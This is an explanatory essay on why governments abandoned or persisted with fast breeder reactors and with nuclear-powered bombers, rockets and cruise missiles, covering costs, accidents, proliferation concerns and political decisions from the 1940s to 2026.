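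Sodium boils at 883°C, well above the reactor's operating temperature, so the sodium does not need the high pressure that keeps water liquid in a conventional reactor. But it burns in air and reacts violently with water, and only thin metal separates it from the water it heats to make steam. It also becomes radioactive as it passes through the core. Designers therefore add a second sodium circuit between the core and the steam generators, which raises the cost. Repairs inside the reactor can take months or years, because engineers have to remove the fuel, drain the sodium and clean out the residue without causing an explosion.

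Breeders also behave differently in an accident. When a conventional reactor loses its water, the neutrons no longer slow down and the chain reaction stops, whereas losing the sodium in a breeder usually speeds the reaction up. A melting core could also collapse into a denser mass and blow itself apart in a small nuclear explosion. Experts disagree about whether such an explosion could break open the building around the reactor. Supporters point to a 1986 experiment on EBR-II, an American test reactor, which shut itself down when operators stopped the flow of coolant. The result was reassuring, but the sodium was still in the reactor, so the experiment did little to show what would happen without it.

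### Four assumptions

Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues (2010), in *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs*, list four assumptions behind the programmes:

1. Uranium was scarce, and a large nuclear industry would soon use up the best deposits.
2. Breeders would quickly become as cheap as conventional reactors.
3. They could be as safe and reliable.
4. Governments could manage the proliferation risk, which is the risk that plutonium separated for fuel would end up in bombs.

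They conclude that all four were wrong. They are critics of breeders, though one of them, Gennadi Pshakin, who wrote the chapter on the Soviet programme, does not share the others' pessimism about the future. The World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, is more hopeful still. Its *Fast Neutron Reactors* says these reactors are "poised to become mainstream" and could destroy some of the longest-lived nuclear waste. But it agrees with the critics about the past. It says it was clear by the 1980s that breeders would not compete with conventional reactors for some time, because of technical problems and because geologists had found plenty of uranium.

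The fear of uranium scarcity was reasonable in 1944, when the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues discussed breeders and nobody knew whether there was enough uranium even for a sizeable number of bombs. It became less reasonable later, when it rested on forecasts of enormous growth in nuclear capacity. *Fast Reactor Development in the United States* (Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel, 2009) cites a 1974 projection by the US Atomic Energy Commission that the country would have about 2,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2008. Actual capacity in 2008 was about 100 gigawatts, and the projected capacity would have produced four times as much electricity as Americans used that year.

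In 2007 the world's reactors needed 67,000 tonnes of uranium. Known deposits that cost less than $130 a kilogram to mine held about 5.5 million tonnes, enough for roughly 80 years, and further exploration was likely to find much more.

### What uranium would have to cost

A breeder costs more to build than a conventional reactor but needs hardly any fresh uranium. It is worth building only if the uranium it saves is worth more than the extra construction cost.

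Demonstration breeders typically cost more than twice as much per kilowatt as conventional reactors. Later ones would presumably have been cheaper, but according to Cochran and colleagues, few people still argued that the difference could fall below 25%, or about $1,000 per kilowatt. For a one-gigawatt plant (a million kilowatts), that is $1 billion. If the owner pays 10% a year to cover interest and repayment, the breeder costs an extra $100 million a year.

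A conventional reactor of that size uses about 180 tonnes of uranium a year. At $130 a kilogram, the price that Cochran and colleagues use, this costs $23 million. The owner of a breeder would therefore pay $100 million to save $23 million. The two are equal only when

uranium price = $100 million ÷ 180,000 kg ≈ $550 per kilogram.

The calculation is rough because it leaves out other fuel costs. A breeder does not need enriched uranium, which would save about $20 million a year at the prices Cochran and colleagues use, but it does need expensive reprocessing and plutonium fuel. They cite a study by Matthew Bunn and others that included these costs and found that a breeder that cost only $200 per kilowatt more to build would need a uranium price of $340 a kilogram to break even. The simple method gives only about $110 a kilogram for the same difference. So the extra fuel costs seem to be larger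 than the savings on enrichment, and the $550 estimate is probably too low.

The price of uranium rose from $6 to $40 a pound in three years during the 1970s. A breeder would have lost money even at the 1976 price of $40 a pound, which is equivalent to about $300 a kilogram in 2006 dollars. By the mid-1980s the price had fallen to $15 a pound.

### Clinch River

American breeders had serious accidents long before the government gave them up. In 1955 nearly half the core of a small test reactor in Idaho melted during an experiment. In 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of sodium coolant in Fermi 1, a breeder that a group of companies had built near Detroit, and two of its 105 fuel assemblies melted. The government kept supporting breeders after both accidents. By 1967 the breeder was the Atomic Energy Commission's largest civilian power programme, and in 1971 President Nixon made a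 working demonstration plant by 1980 the top priority of his energy policy.

The Clinch River reactor in Tennessee was to have a capacity of 350 megawatts. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that it would cost $699 million, and electricity companies promised $257 million of this. The estimate reached $1.7 billion in 1974 and more than $4 billion in 1983. Under the contract, the government had to pay almost all of the increase.

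India changed the debate in 1974 by exploding a nuclear device. It had separated the plutonium with help from Atoms for Peace, an American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology, and had cited its interest in breeders as the justification. Brazil, Pakistan and South Korea had meanwhile ordered reprocessing plants from France and Germany, and American officials suspected that all three wanted plutonium for weapons. A country that builds breeders has to separate plutonium routinely, so the United States was promoting a technology that would give others both a reason and the skills to do so.

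In October 1976 President Ford said that reprocessing should not go ahead unless the world could overcome the risk of nuclear proliferation. The following spring President Carter put off commercial reprocessing indefinitely and suspended the licensing of the Clinch River breeder reactor. He was trying to stop his own government's project because of the danger it posed to others, much as some of Nixon's advisers had hoped that giving up biological weapons would discourage other countries from making them. Carter's advisers had also told him that the Atomic Energy Commission had greatly exaggerated the coming uranium shortage, so he did not think he was giving up anything the country needed.

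Carter could not end the project alone, and Congress kept funding it. Since the builders could not start work on the site, they ordered parts and stored them. President Reagan restarted the licensing in 1981, and by the end of 1982 most of the components had arrived or were on order.

Carter had failed to stop the reactor, but its cost ended the project. Conservative groups turned against it, partly because of a 1982 paper by Henry Sokolski for the Heritage Foundation, a think tank. He reported that for breeders to break even, uranium would have to cost nearly 18 times its price at the time. Congress cut off the money in October 1983, after the government and the companies had spent about $1.7 billion on a reactor that never produced electricity.

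Cochran and colleagues conclude that safety played some part, but proliferation and poor economics mattered more. Two of them, Thomas Cochran and Frank von Hippel, had argued against the breeder in a 1977 report to the government, so they are not neutral about why it failed. Still, their explanation fits the order of events. Carter delayed the reactor because of concerns about proliferation, but those concerns did not persuade Congress to cancel it. The delay probably contributed to the cancellation anyway, because the cost rose during those years and the expected uranium shortage did not come.

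Argonne, the laboratory behind many of the American designs, kept looking for ways to revive the technology. It promoted a new version called the Integral Fast Reactor until 1994, when Congress stopped funding it but let the research on reprocessing continue as an "actinide recycling project". In 2006 the George W. Bush administration proposed fast reactors that would destroy plutonium instead of breeding it, a plan the Obama administration dropped. The programme seems to have returned under new names, but mostly as paper studies, and the government did not build another demonstration breeder.

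### Superphénix and ASTRID

France had little oil or gas and wanted to depend less on other countries for energy. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing said that breeders could give French uranium an energy value comparable to that of Saudi Arabia's oil. In 1976 his government decided to build Superphénix, a 1,200-megawatt breeder at Creys-Malville, near Lyon. Électricité de France (EDF), the state electricity company, would own it together with German and Italian utilities.

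The reactor met strong opposition from the start. About 1,300 scientists from the Geneva region wrote to four governments to object. In July 1977 some 50,000 people demonstrated near the site, and riot police threw grenades that killed a teacher, Vital Michalon. Three days later the industry minister said construction would continue.

When Superphénix began supplying electricity in January 1986, its construction cost had risen by 80%, to 26 billion francs. The French Atomic Energy Commission calculated that each kilowatt had cost 2.58 times as much as in a conventional reactor. Uranium was cheap again and France already had at least a dozen more reactors than it needed, so the original reason for building Superphénix no longer applied. The government still kept it for another 11 years, as the pessimistic argument would predict.

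Superphénix did not run for most of that time. In 1987 operators found a large sodium leak in a tank used for moving fuel. They could not repair the tank, and the reactor stayed shut for nearly two years while they developed another way to move fuel and got it approved. In 1990 air leaked into the sodium, and then heavy snow brought down the roof of the turbine hall. The next year the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, cancelled the reactor's restart licence after opponents sued. The reactor did not get a new licence until 1994.

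Superphénix produced 8.2 billion kilowatt-hours in its lifetime, less than 7% of what it could have produced at full power. It cost about 65 billion francs, or $14 billion in 2007 dollars, including dismantling. That is about $1.70 per kilowatt-hour, compared with 6 or 7 cents from a new conventional reactor.

Superphénix ran fairly well in 1996, producing almost half of its lifetime output in that one year. But the Court of Auditors put its running costs at 1.7 billion francs a year, and the electricity it produced in 1996 was worth only about 1 billion. At that price, the reactor would have had to run at about 60% of its capacity to cover its running costs, and it had managed roughly 35% in its best year. These figures weakened the otherwise reasonable argument for keeping the reactor because the construction money was gone whatever the government did.

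Operators shut Superphénix down for maintenance on Christmas Eve 1996. The Conseil d'État cancelled its licence again in February 1997, and in June the new prime minister, Lionel Jospin, told parliament that the government would abandon the reactor. His coalition included the Greens, who had made closing Superphénix the first point of their election platform. The formal decision followed in February 1998.

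The World Nuclear Association says that France closed Superphénix for political reasons. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Status of Fast Reactor Research and Technology Development* attributes the closure to low uranium prices and slow growth in nuclear power. These accounts are compatible. The Greens had wanted the reactor closed for years but had not been in government, and by 1997 it had few defenders. Some of EDF's senior managers had long thought it an expensive mistake.

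Breeders also had some military value for France, because the plutonium in the blanket is unusually good for weapons. Cochran and colleagues write that France used Phénix, a smaller breeder that ran from 1973 to 2009, to make plutonium for its bombs. General Jean Thiry, a former director of the French nuclear test sites, defended Superphénix in 1987 for its "plutonium of extraordinary military quality".

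The World Nuclear Association disputes this account of Phénix. It says operators tried to get as much energy as possible from the fuel, which spoils the plutonium for weapons, and put all the plutonium back into the reactor. The first point applies to fuel in the core, but the disputed account is about the blanket. In any case, France had dropped the idea of using Superphénix for defence by 1986, so the armed forces lost little when it closed in the 1990s.

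France continued some work on fast reactors. In 2010 the government agreed to fund the design of a 600-megawatt prototype called ASTRID, and Japan later joined. France committed about €1 billion to the project. In June 2018 the government cut the planned size to between 100 and 200 megawatts to save money, and said a commercial fast reactor was no longer a high priority. In August 2019, when ASTRID was still a design, the Atomic Energy Commission said it had no plans to build the reactor in the short or medium term.

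France also kept its reprocessing plants, which it had expanded partly to supply breeders. It now has no breeders to use the plutonium, so it puts some into fuel for conventional reactors.

### Kalkar

West Germany began building a 300-megawatt breeder at Kalkar, near the Dutch border, in 1973, with Belgium and the Netherlands as partners. The builders finished it in the mid-1980s but never loaded the fuel.

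*It's time to give up on breeder reactors* (Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues, 2010) says that fear of an explosion in the core convinced Germany to scrap its breeder reactor. This leaves out a conflict between the federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. The federal government had paid for much of the reactor and wanted to open it, but needed permits from the state. The Social Democrats, who governed the state, refused them on safety grounds, and after Chernobyl they had little reason to change their minds. The federal government gave up in March 1991. Uranium was also so cheap that the electricity companies had no pressing need for a breeder.

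Kalkar cost about $4 billion, and its owners sold it to an amusement-park operator for $3.3 million. Like the Zwentendorf plant in Austria, it was ready for fuel when the country abandoned it, so almost all the construction money was lost. Safety concerns mattered more at Kalkar than at Superphénix. But a government that had not promoted the reactor blocked it; the sponsor itself did not decide that it was too dangerous.

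### Monju

Japan's prototype, Monju, had a capacity of 280 megawatts and stood on the coast of Fukui Prefecture. It began supplying electricity in August 1995. That December, during tests at 40% power, sodium leaked from a pipe in the second circuit and caught fire. The sodium was not radioactive and nobody was hurt, but the operator lost many people's trust by releasing an edited video that hid the extent of the damage.

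Monju did not run again until May 2010. A few months later a fuel-handling machine weighing about three tonnes fell into the reactor vessel. After the Fukushima accident Japan set up a stricter nuclear regulator, which found that Monju's operator had failed to inspect thousands of components. In 2015 the regulator told the government to find a different operator, but the government could not find a suitable one.

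In December 2016 the government decided to close Monju. The reactor had cost more than 1 trillion yen (about $9 billion) and had run for only about 250 days in 22 years. Officials estimated that restarting it would cost at least another 540 billion yen. The fire had badly damaged the project, but the government spent two decades trying to save it and stopped when it faced this further cost.

The Japanese government still says it wants fast reactors. It has postponed a larger demonstration plant, but it expects to restart Joyo, a small experimental reactor, in the 2026 financial year. Cochran and colleagues argue persuasively that Japan is reluctant to give up the breeder because it is the official justification for reprocessing the country's used nuclear fuel. If the government dropped the breeder, power station operators would find it harder to justify sending their used fuel away for reprocessing,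 and might have nowhere else to put it.

### What the programmes cost altogether

Two estimates of total spending on breeders, published in the same year by largely the same people, differ by a factor of two. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' press release *History and status of fast breeder reactor programs worldwide* (2010) gives more than $50 billion. A few months later, Cochran and colleagues gave about $100 billion.

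The smaller figure seems to come from the roughly $50 billion, in 2007 dollars, that industrial democracies reported spending on nuclear research between 1974 and 2007. France reported only $1 billion of this, although Superphénix alone cost about $14 billion, and the total excludes Russia and the Soviet Union, which spent an estimated $12 billion. Adding the missing French, Soviet and Russian spending brings the total to about $75 billion, still without India or anything governments spent before 1974. The larger figure also covers demonstration reactors around the world.

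But the $50 billion includes research on other kinds of nuclear reactor. Neither total is precise, and the true one was probably between them. Either is far more than the United States spent on the supersonic airliner.

### Why Russia, India and China carried on

Three large countries did not follow the others. Cochran and colleagues attribute this to their nuclear establishments' ability to get money from the state. That may be true, but it can't be the whole explanation, because France and Japan also had powerful nuclear establishments.

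Russia's 600-megawatt BN-600 breeder has worked tolerably well, supplying electricity since 1980. It had 27 sodium leaks between 1980 and 1997, 14 of which caused fires. Its designers had expected leaks, so they put the steam generators in separate bunkers and added a spare, which allowed the reactor to keep running during repairs. The operators were also willing to accept fires that might have closed a reactor elsewhere. Because BN-600 has run mostly on enriched uranium, its record shows that a large sodium-cooled reactor can be dependable, but not that breeding is economical.

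Russia added the BN-800 in 2014 and is building a 300-megawatt reactor cooled by molten lead, which, unlike sodium, does not react with water. Russia plans to start building the larger BN-1200 in about 2027.

India has little uranium but about a third of the world's thorium, a metal that reactors can turn into nuclear fuel. According to the IAEA, India's uranium could run 10 gigawatts of conventional reactors for 40 years. The same uranium could run 530 gigawatts of breeders for a century if it were used repeatedly. Breeders would also help make the fuel that India needs to start using its thorium.

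After India's 1974 nuclear test, most countries refused to sell it nuclear fuel and equipment until 2008. The test turned American presidents against plutonium fuel, but the loss of imports gave India a stronger reason to want it. India can now import uranium but has continued with its breeder, which suggests that scarcity is not the only motive. Its officials value energy independence, and India has kept the reactor outside international inspections. Cochran and colleagues estimate that the reactor could make up to 140 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for more than 20 bombs.

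Builders began work on the 500-megawatt reactor, at Kalpakkam in Tamil Nadu, in 2004 and expected to finish in 2010. It achieved its first sustained chain reaction on 6 April 2026, as NDTV's *India Enters New Nuclear Era As Kalpakkam Reactor Attains Criticality* (2026) reported. Anil Kakodkar, a former head of India's Department of Atomic Energy, said the country was now on its way to getting 80 to 100 times more energy from its uranium, according to Khaleej Times' *India hits nuclear breakthrough with successful test of prototype fast breeder reactor* (2026). But the plant is still unfinished, and in September the company building it said it expected to complete the work by March 2027, according to Aaj Tak's *भारत का न्यूक्लियर विस्तार प्लान*.

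China started later, when it was building conventional reactors quickly and could expect its demand for uranium to grow. It has had a small experimental fast reactor since 2010 and a 600-megawatt demonstration reactor since 2023, and it plans a commercial one of at least 1,000 megawatts from 2034. The US Defense Department suspects that China also wants plutonium for warheads.

The United States is again supporting a sodium-cooled fast reactor. TerraPower, a company co-founded by Bill Gates, is building the reactor, called Natrium, in Wyoming, and the Department of Energy has agreed to pay up to half the cost. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a construction permit in 2026, but TerraPower still needs an operating licence before it can start the reactor. Natrium uses fast neutrons and sodium coolant, as the older designs did, but it is not a breeder. It will run on enriched uranium,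 without a plant to separate plutonium from the used fuel.

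## Nuclear-powered aircraft and nuclear rockets

Before the breeder became its largest civilian project, the US Atomic Energy Commission spent years trying to power aircraft and rockets with nuclear reactors. The US government worked on a nuclear-powered bomber from 1946 to 1961, a nuclear rocket from 1955 to 1973 and a nuclear-powered cruise missile from 1957 to 1964, and abandoned all three.

Although a flying reactor can crash, the recorded reasons for abandoning these programmes are mostly unrelated to danger. The bomber never flew on nuclear power and was unlikely to be useful. The missile and rocket engines worked well in ground tests, so they are better evidence of what a sponsor does with a technology that succeeds.

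### How a reactor would power a bomber

A jet engine compresses air, heats it by burning fuel and lets the hot gas rush out of the back. In a nuclear jet engine, a reactor heats the air instead. A kilogram of uranium can release more than a million times as much energy as a kilogram of jet fuel, so a nuclear bomber could in principle stay up until its crew was exhausted. The General Accounting Office's 1963 audit for Congress, *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program*, gives range and endurance as the basic reason for the programme.

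Engineers worked on two designs. In General Electric's "direct cycle", air flowed through the reactor and picked up heat from the fuel elements. This was simple, but it needed a large reactor, and the air came out slightly radioactive. In Pratt & Whitney's "indirect cycle", liquid metal carried the heat from the reactor to radiators in the jet engine. This allowed a smaller reactor but depended on a new alloy and a coolant that nobody had used in a reactor before.

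The main difficulty was protecting the crew from radiation. A running reactor gives off neutrons and gamma rays, and stopping them takes a thick, heavy shield. A submarine can carry such a shield because the water supports its weight, but an aircraft has to lift it. A heavier shield requires more thrust and a more powerful reactor, which gives off more radiation and needs a heavier shield. A nuclear bomber also would not get much lighter in flight, whereas an ordinary one does as it burns fuel.

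Designers tried to save weight by dividing the shielding between the reactor and the crew's cabin, which they placed far forward. This left the rest of the aircraft exposed, so they had to find tyres, oils, insulation and electronics that could withstand radiation. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Triumph of Political Gravity over Nuclear Flight* (2024), the hangar's designers expected the aircraft to weigh at least 600,000 pounds. The B-52, the largest American bomber of the time, weighed less than 500,000 pounds fully loaded.

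### The ground tests and the NB-36H

General Electric tested its reactors in the Idaho desert. At the end of 1955, operators started a modified jet engine on ordinary fuel and gradually raised the power of the reactor connected to it. As the temperature rose, a valve cut off the fuel, and the engine kept running on nuclear heat alone. But the assembly weighed 80 tons and travelled on rails, because the engineers had not yet tried to make it small enough to fly. It also produced more gamma radiation than they had expected, so an aircraft would need even more shielding.

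General Electric used a second version to test materials at up to 2,800°F. A third version had its reactor and engines laid out horizontally, as in an aircraft, and a shield of the type meant for flight. By January 1961 it had started two jet engines without chemical fuel.

These tests showed that a reactor could run a jet engine, but not that it could power a useful aircraft. Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, complained in July 1959 that the programme had spent most of its $900 million on attempts to fly early and very little on developing a better reactor. He thought the programme was still at least four years from an engine that could "just barely fly".

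The United States flew a reactor in a converted B-36 bomber, the NB-36H, but the reactor did not power the aircraft. Smithsonian Magazine's *The World Wasn't Ready for Nuclear-Powered Bombers* (2025) explains that it was there to test the shielding and the effects of radiation on equipment. The NB-36H flew 47 times between 1955 and 1957, for a total of 215 hours, and the reactor ran for 89 of those hours. The National Interest's *Flying Chernobyl* describes a four-ton lead disc in the fuselage, a lead-lined cockpit and windows a foot thick.

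The NB-36H flights showed that people could work in an aircraft with a running reactor behind them. But Garthoff (2016), in *Swallow and Caspian Sea*, puts the reactor's power at only three megawatts. Oak Ridge National Laboratory was planning a 60-megawatt reactor just to investigate the engineering problems of a nuclear bomber, and a fast, high-flying bomber would have needed more power still. The flights therefore left the hardest part of the weight problem unsolved.

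### What a crash would release

As a reactor runs, its fuel fills with fission products, the radioactive fragments of split atoms. They stay inside as long as the fuel is intact, but a crash could break or melt it. In 1948 the Lexington Project, a group of experts who met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned that crashes were to be expected and that "the site of a crash will be uninhabitable".

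In 1957 safety staff in Idaho tested how a fire would affect reactor fuel. They hung a used fuel element over a pool of burning jet fuel, and after two hours it was essentially intact. They then heated an element in an electric furnace, where it melted within 90 seconds and released a radioactive cloud. The wind changed and carried the cloud over another part of the site, though radiation there was barely above normal.

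The first result was reassuring, but the fuel element was old and came from a different kind of reactor. Recently used fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so it might melt even without a fire if a crash cut off the cooling.

To reduce the danger, General Electric planned for bombers returning from a mission to shut down their reactors at the American coast and continue on ordinary fuel along a sparsely populated route. If a bomber crashed, emergency crews would cover the wreck with foam.

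Other officials were less willing to accept the risk. In December 1957 a Pentagon-appointed committee advised against peacetime test flights over the continental United States if a crash could release a significant amount of fission products. A year later the Atomic Energy Commission refused to allow test flights from Idaho or any of its other sites. It told the Air Force to fly from an island or the coast, and only over the ocean. An $8 million hangar was already under construction in Idaho, but it never held an aircraft, and the planned four-mile runway was never built.

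The Air Force continued to plan test flights from the coast. As with the American supersonic airliner, officials responded to the hazard by restricting where the aircraft could fly, which made it less useful but did not end the programme.

### Cancellations that did not last

The Lexington Project had estimated that getting a nuclear aircraft into the air would take at least 15 years and $1 billion, and that guided missiles might have made it obsolete by then. The Air Force preferred the study's statement that there was a strong probability that some version of nuclear flight could be achieved. The estimate was good, if slightly optimistic. When the programme ended after 15 years, it had cost $1.04 billion and no aircraft had flown on nuclear power.

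The government twice seemed to have given up the bomber before it finally did. In April 1953 the National Security Council decided that national security did not require the existing programme. The Air Force lost its new funding but continued the work with money left over from earlier years, and by November 1954 it and the Atomic Energy Commission were calling the need urgent. In 1955 the Air Force asked for a bomber that could cruise near the speed of sound, fly faster than sound near its target and enter service in 1963. Officials cancelled that design in December 1956 because the predicted weight had grown and the supersonic range shrunk. Within a year, General Electric was again working towards flight.

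Local jobs help explain why the programme survived. After the scare of 1953, people in south-east Idaho wanted an ally on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission for Congress. Senator Henry Dworshak of Idaho got a seat. The committee became one of the bomber's strongest supporters. By 1961 contractors employed more than 7,000 people on the programme.

Fear of the Soviet Union also helped the nuclear aircraft program. After the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, a subcommittee of the Joint Committee appealed directly to President Eisenhower to support the aircraft. In February 1958 he decided against an early flight because he thought it would take effort away from building something the military could use.

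On 1 December 1958 the trade magazine Aviation Week reported that the Soviet Union was already flight-testing a nuclear-powered bomber near Moscow. The article included dimensions and drawings, and the magazine's editor blamed American leaders for timidity and penny-pinching. No such bomber existed. Garthoff, who compared the article with secret intelligence estimates from the time, concludes that most of it was invented to win support for the American programme.

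A blog post, *"Av Week" and the Soviet Atomic Bomber*, argues instead that the magazine was relying in good faith on material from General Electric. That is possible, since the company had studied a nuclear jet engine described in a Soviet book early in 1958. But GAO reported that the company had found no evidence that anyone was building the engine.

The article may have made it harder to cancel the bomber outright, but it did not win approval for a flight. When the article appeared, the Pentagon had just refused to pay for flight tests, and in July 1959 it put off planning them until one of the more advanced engines had proved feasible and potentially useful. Spending continued nevertheless, and the Joint Committee had already complained in February 1959 that $150 million a year was going to a "holding operation" that let officials avoid a decision.

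American test flights encouraged the Soviet Union's own nuclear aircraft programme. Soviet intelligence services learned of an NB-36H flight in December 1955 and took it as a step towards a nuclear bomber, and a project that had been a low priority received more support. In the summer of 1961 the Soviets flew a reactor in a modified Tu-95 bomber. Like the reactor in the NB-36H, it did not power the aircraft, and the Soviets soon had the same trouble with shielding as the Americans.

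### Kennedy cancels the bomber

By 1961 the nuclear-powered bomber had two substitutes, the conventional bomber refuelled in flight and the ballistic missile. In January 1957 three B-52s had flown nonstop around the world in a little over 45 hours. Military planners quoted in Time's *Slow Bird* thought aerial refuelling had already removed most of the nuclear aircraft's advantage in endurance, and that missiles would soon make both kinds of bomber obsolete. A ballistic missile could reach the Soviet Union in about half an hour, and there was no effective defence against it.

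The armed services did not all support the aircraft. The Joint Chiefs of Staff said in June 1959 that it had considerable military potential and that they wanted flight tests, but they could not state a military requirement for it or say what weapon it would carry. They later endorsed biological weapons more strongly, but Nixon still abolished them.

On 28 March 1961, two months after taking office, President Kennedy asked Congress to end the nuclear-powered aircraft programme. In his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (Kennedy, 1961), he wrote that the government had spent nearly 15 years and about $1 billion, yet the chance of a militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable future was "still very remote". Reaching the first experimental flight would have required at least another $1 billion. A fleet would have cost more, since General Electric had estimated in 1956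 that the programme would need about $2.5 billion to deliver engines for the first 30 bombers.

The documented reasons for cancelling the nuclear aircraft are cost and lack of military use. Kennedy did not mention the danger of a crash. His paragraph on the aircraft did not mention missiles either, but they were central to the rest of the message. He asked for ten more submarines armed with Polaris missiles and asked to double production capacity for Minuteman missiles. He also reduced the B-70, a conventional bomber meant to fly at three times the speed of sound, to a few prototypes, because missiles would do most of its job.

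Time's *Grounded by the Budget* reported that the manufacturers protested. General Electric disputed both the extra $1 billion and the claim that useful nuclear flight was remote, according to LA Daily Mirror's *Kennedy Kills Project to Build Atomic Airplane* (2011). But the government sent termination notices two days after the message, and this time the programme was not revived. Some of the scientists stayed on to study high-temperature materials and reactors, with a first-year budget of about $20 million.

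Eisenhower had made the decision easier by halving the funding in his last budget and proposing to continue only one of the two engines, without saying which. The missiles forecast in 1953 were also entering service by 1961, so the Air Force could no longer argue convincingly that it needed the aircraft.

### Rover and NERVA

Kennedy still supported nuclear engines for rockets. In May 1961, in the speech that proposed landing a man on the Moon, he asked Congress for another $23 million to speed up Project Rover, the nuclear rocket program. The same office had managed both Rover and the nuclear bomber until August 1960.

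Rover had begun in 1955 at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, partly to develop a possible engine for long-range missiles. Chemical rockets proved good enough for missiles, and the new space agency, NASA, took over the Air Force's part of the programme. NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission then started NERVA (Nuclear Engine for Rocket Vehicle Application) to turn the Los Alamos reactors into an engine for space travel.

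A nuclear rocket pumps liquid hydrogen through a reactor, which heats it to about 2,000°C, and then expels the gas from a nozzle. The gas leaves much faster than the exhaust of a chemical rocket, even though it is cooler, because hydrogen molecules have only a ninth of the mass of the water molecules that burning hydrogen produces.

Engineers measure a rocket's efficiency by its specific impulse, the number of seconds for which a pound of propellant can provide a pound of thrust. A good engine that burns hydrogen and oxygen reaches about 450 seconds, which corresponds to an exhaust speed of 4.4 kilometres per second. The planned NERVA engine was to reach 825 seconds, or 8.1 kilometres per second. The saving in propellant follows from the rocket equation:

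starting mass ÷ final mass = e^(change in speed ÷ exhaust speed).

A spacecraft in low Earth orbit needs to gain a little less than 4 kilometres per second to set off for Mars. For a gain of 4 kilometres per second, propellant would make up about 60% of the starting mass with the chemical engine and 39% with the nuclear one. The difference is larger for a round trip, because the spacecraft must also carry the propellant for every later manoeuvre.

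NERVA was to produce 75,000 pounds of thrust, about a third as much as the J-2 engine in the upper stages of the Saturn V Moon rocket. That was too little to lift a large rocket off the ground but plenty for a spacecraft already in orbit. Shielding was easier than in a bomber because the engine would run for about an hour instead of days, and the crew would sit at the other end of a long spacecraft, behind a tank of hydrogen.

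Early tests in the Nevada desert went badly. In 1962 vibrations broke up the core of one reactor and threw pieces of fuel out of the nozzle. Engineers traced the vibrations to the flow of hydrogen and had solved the problem by 1964. In December 1967 a NERVA reactor ran at full power for an hour, and the next year a larger Los Alamos reactor exceeded 4,000 megawatts, more than most nuclear power stations produce. In 1969 a complete experimental engine started and stopped 28 times. No nuclear rocket had flown, but by then the engineers had met most of their ground-testing goals.

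In 1965 the laboratory deliberately destroyed a reactor to see how far the fuel would spread. Later that year another reactor ran out of hydrogen during a test and overheated, and workers had to clean up the radioactive debris. The government continued the programme after both events.

NERVA was left without a mission that needed a nuclear engine. In 1969 a group of advisers proposed an expedition to Mars in the 1980s, but Nixon declined to commit the country to it. NASA also stopped making the Saturn V, which would have carried the engine into orbit. The Apollo landings were ending, and NASA's next big project was the Space Shuttle, which did not require nuclear propulsion.

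Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, home to Los Alamos, had led Congress in protecting the programme for years. He retired in January 1973, the same month the administration ended it. By then the government had spent about $1.4 billion on it.

The usual explanation is that the programme lost its mission and then its budget, which fits this sequence well. Danger was at most a minor reason. NERVA is therefore a good example of a government abandoning a technology that worked, although it had already given up the only mission that required it.

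### Pluto and Burevestnik

Project Pluto avoided the problem that had defeated the nuclear bomber because it had no crew to protect. In 1957, the Livermore laboratory in California began work on a reactor for a missile that would fly low at about three times the speed of sound and drop several hydrogen bombs. Its engine was a ramjet, which has no compressor and relies on the missile's speed to force air in, so ordinary rockets would launch the missile and bring it up to speed before the reactor took over.

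In May 1964, Project Pluto, a US program to build a nuclear-powered cruise missile, ran a full-scale reactor in Nevada for about five minutes at roughly 500 megawatts. The government cancelled the project that July, after spending about $260 million. The main reason was that ballistic missiles reached their targets much sooner and were harder to intercept.

Safety probably mattered more here than it did for the bomber. The missile would have flown low over allied countries on its way to the Soviet Union, with a deafening shock wave and an unshielded reactor. Testing it was also a problem, because a missile that could fly for hours might go out of control and head for a city. Planners considered flying it over the Pacific and then sinking it in deep water. Some officials also thought the weapon was too provocative, since the Soviets might feel they had to build their own. But these objections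 had existed for years, and they became much easier to accept once the country had a better missile.

The American decision has lasted more than sixty years, but it did not stop other countries from pursuing nuclear-powered flight. In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was developing Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile with practically unlimited range. In August 2019 an explosion at a test site on the White Sea killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company. American officials believed the workers had been recovering one of the missiles from the sea.

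Russia continued to work on nuclear-powered missiles. In October 2025 its chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, told Putin that a Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. Norway's military intelligence service confirmed a launch from the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, but Russia is the only source for the distance and the engine's performance. Gerasimov's figures imply an average speed of about 930 kilometres an hour, much slower than Pluto would have flown.

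Putin presented Burevestnik as an answer to American missile defences. The United States gave up Pluto when it could count on ballistic missiles getting through, whereas Russia says it can no longer count on that. Many Western analysts doubt that Russia needs Burevestnik, because American defences could not stop a large Russian attack with ordinary missiles. Still, a weapon's military value to its sponsor depends on what the sponsor believes. A government may return to an abandoned weapon, or take up one that a rival has abandoned, if it loses confidence in the substitute.

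### DRACO and later plans

The United States has also returned to the nuclear rocket. A secret military programme worked on one from the late 1980s until the early 1990s. In 2023 NASA joined DRACO, a project of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to fly a nuclear rocket engine in orbit by 2027. Lockheed Martin was to build the spacecraft and BWX Technologies the reactor. Operators would not start the reactor until it reached a high orbit, so that it would contain very few fission products if the launch failed.

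DARPA and NASA gave up DRACO in 2025. Rob McHenry, DARPA's deputy director, said that launches had become so much cheaper that saving propellant no longer justified the large development cost. DARPA had also come to think that nuclear electric propulsion might suit its needs better. In that system, a reactor generates electricity for thrusters that produce very little thrust but use far less propellant. NASA's budget proposal for 2026 described nuclear propulsion as expensive and many years away, and said it had not been chosen for any deep-space mission.

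The stated reasons for ending DRACO were its cost, the lack of a mission, and a cheaper substitute. The first two were also given for ending NERVA. Safety may have contributed indirectly. In the 1960s engineers could release a reactor's exhaust into the desert air, but a modern ground test would need equipment to capture it, which makes testing slower and more expensive.

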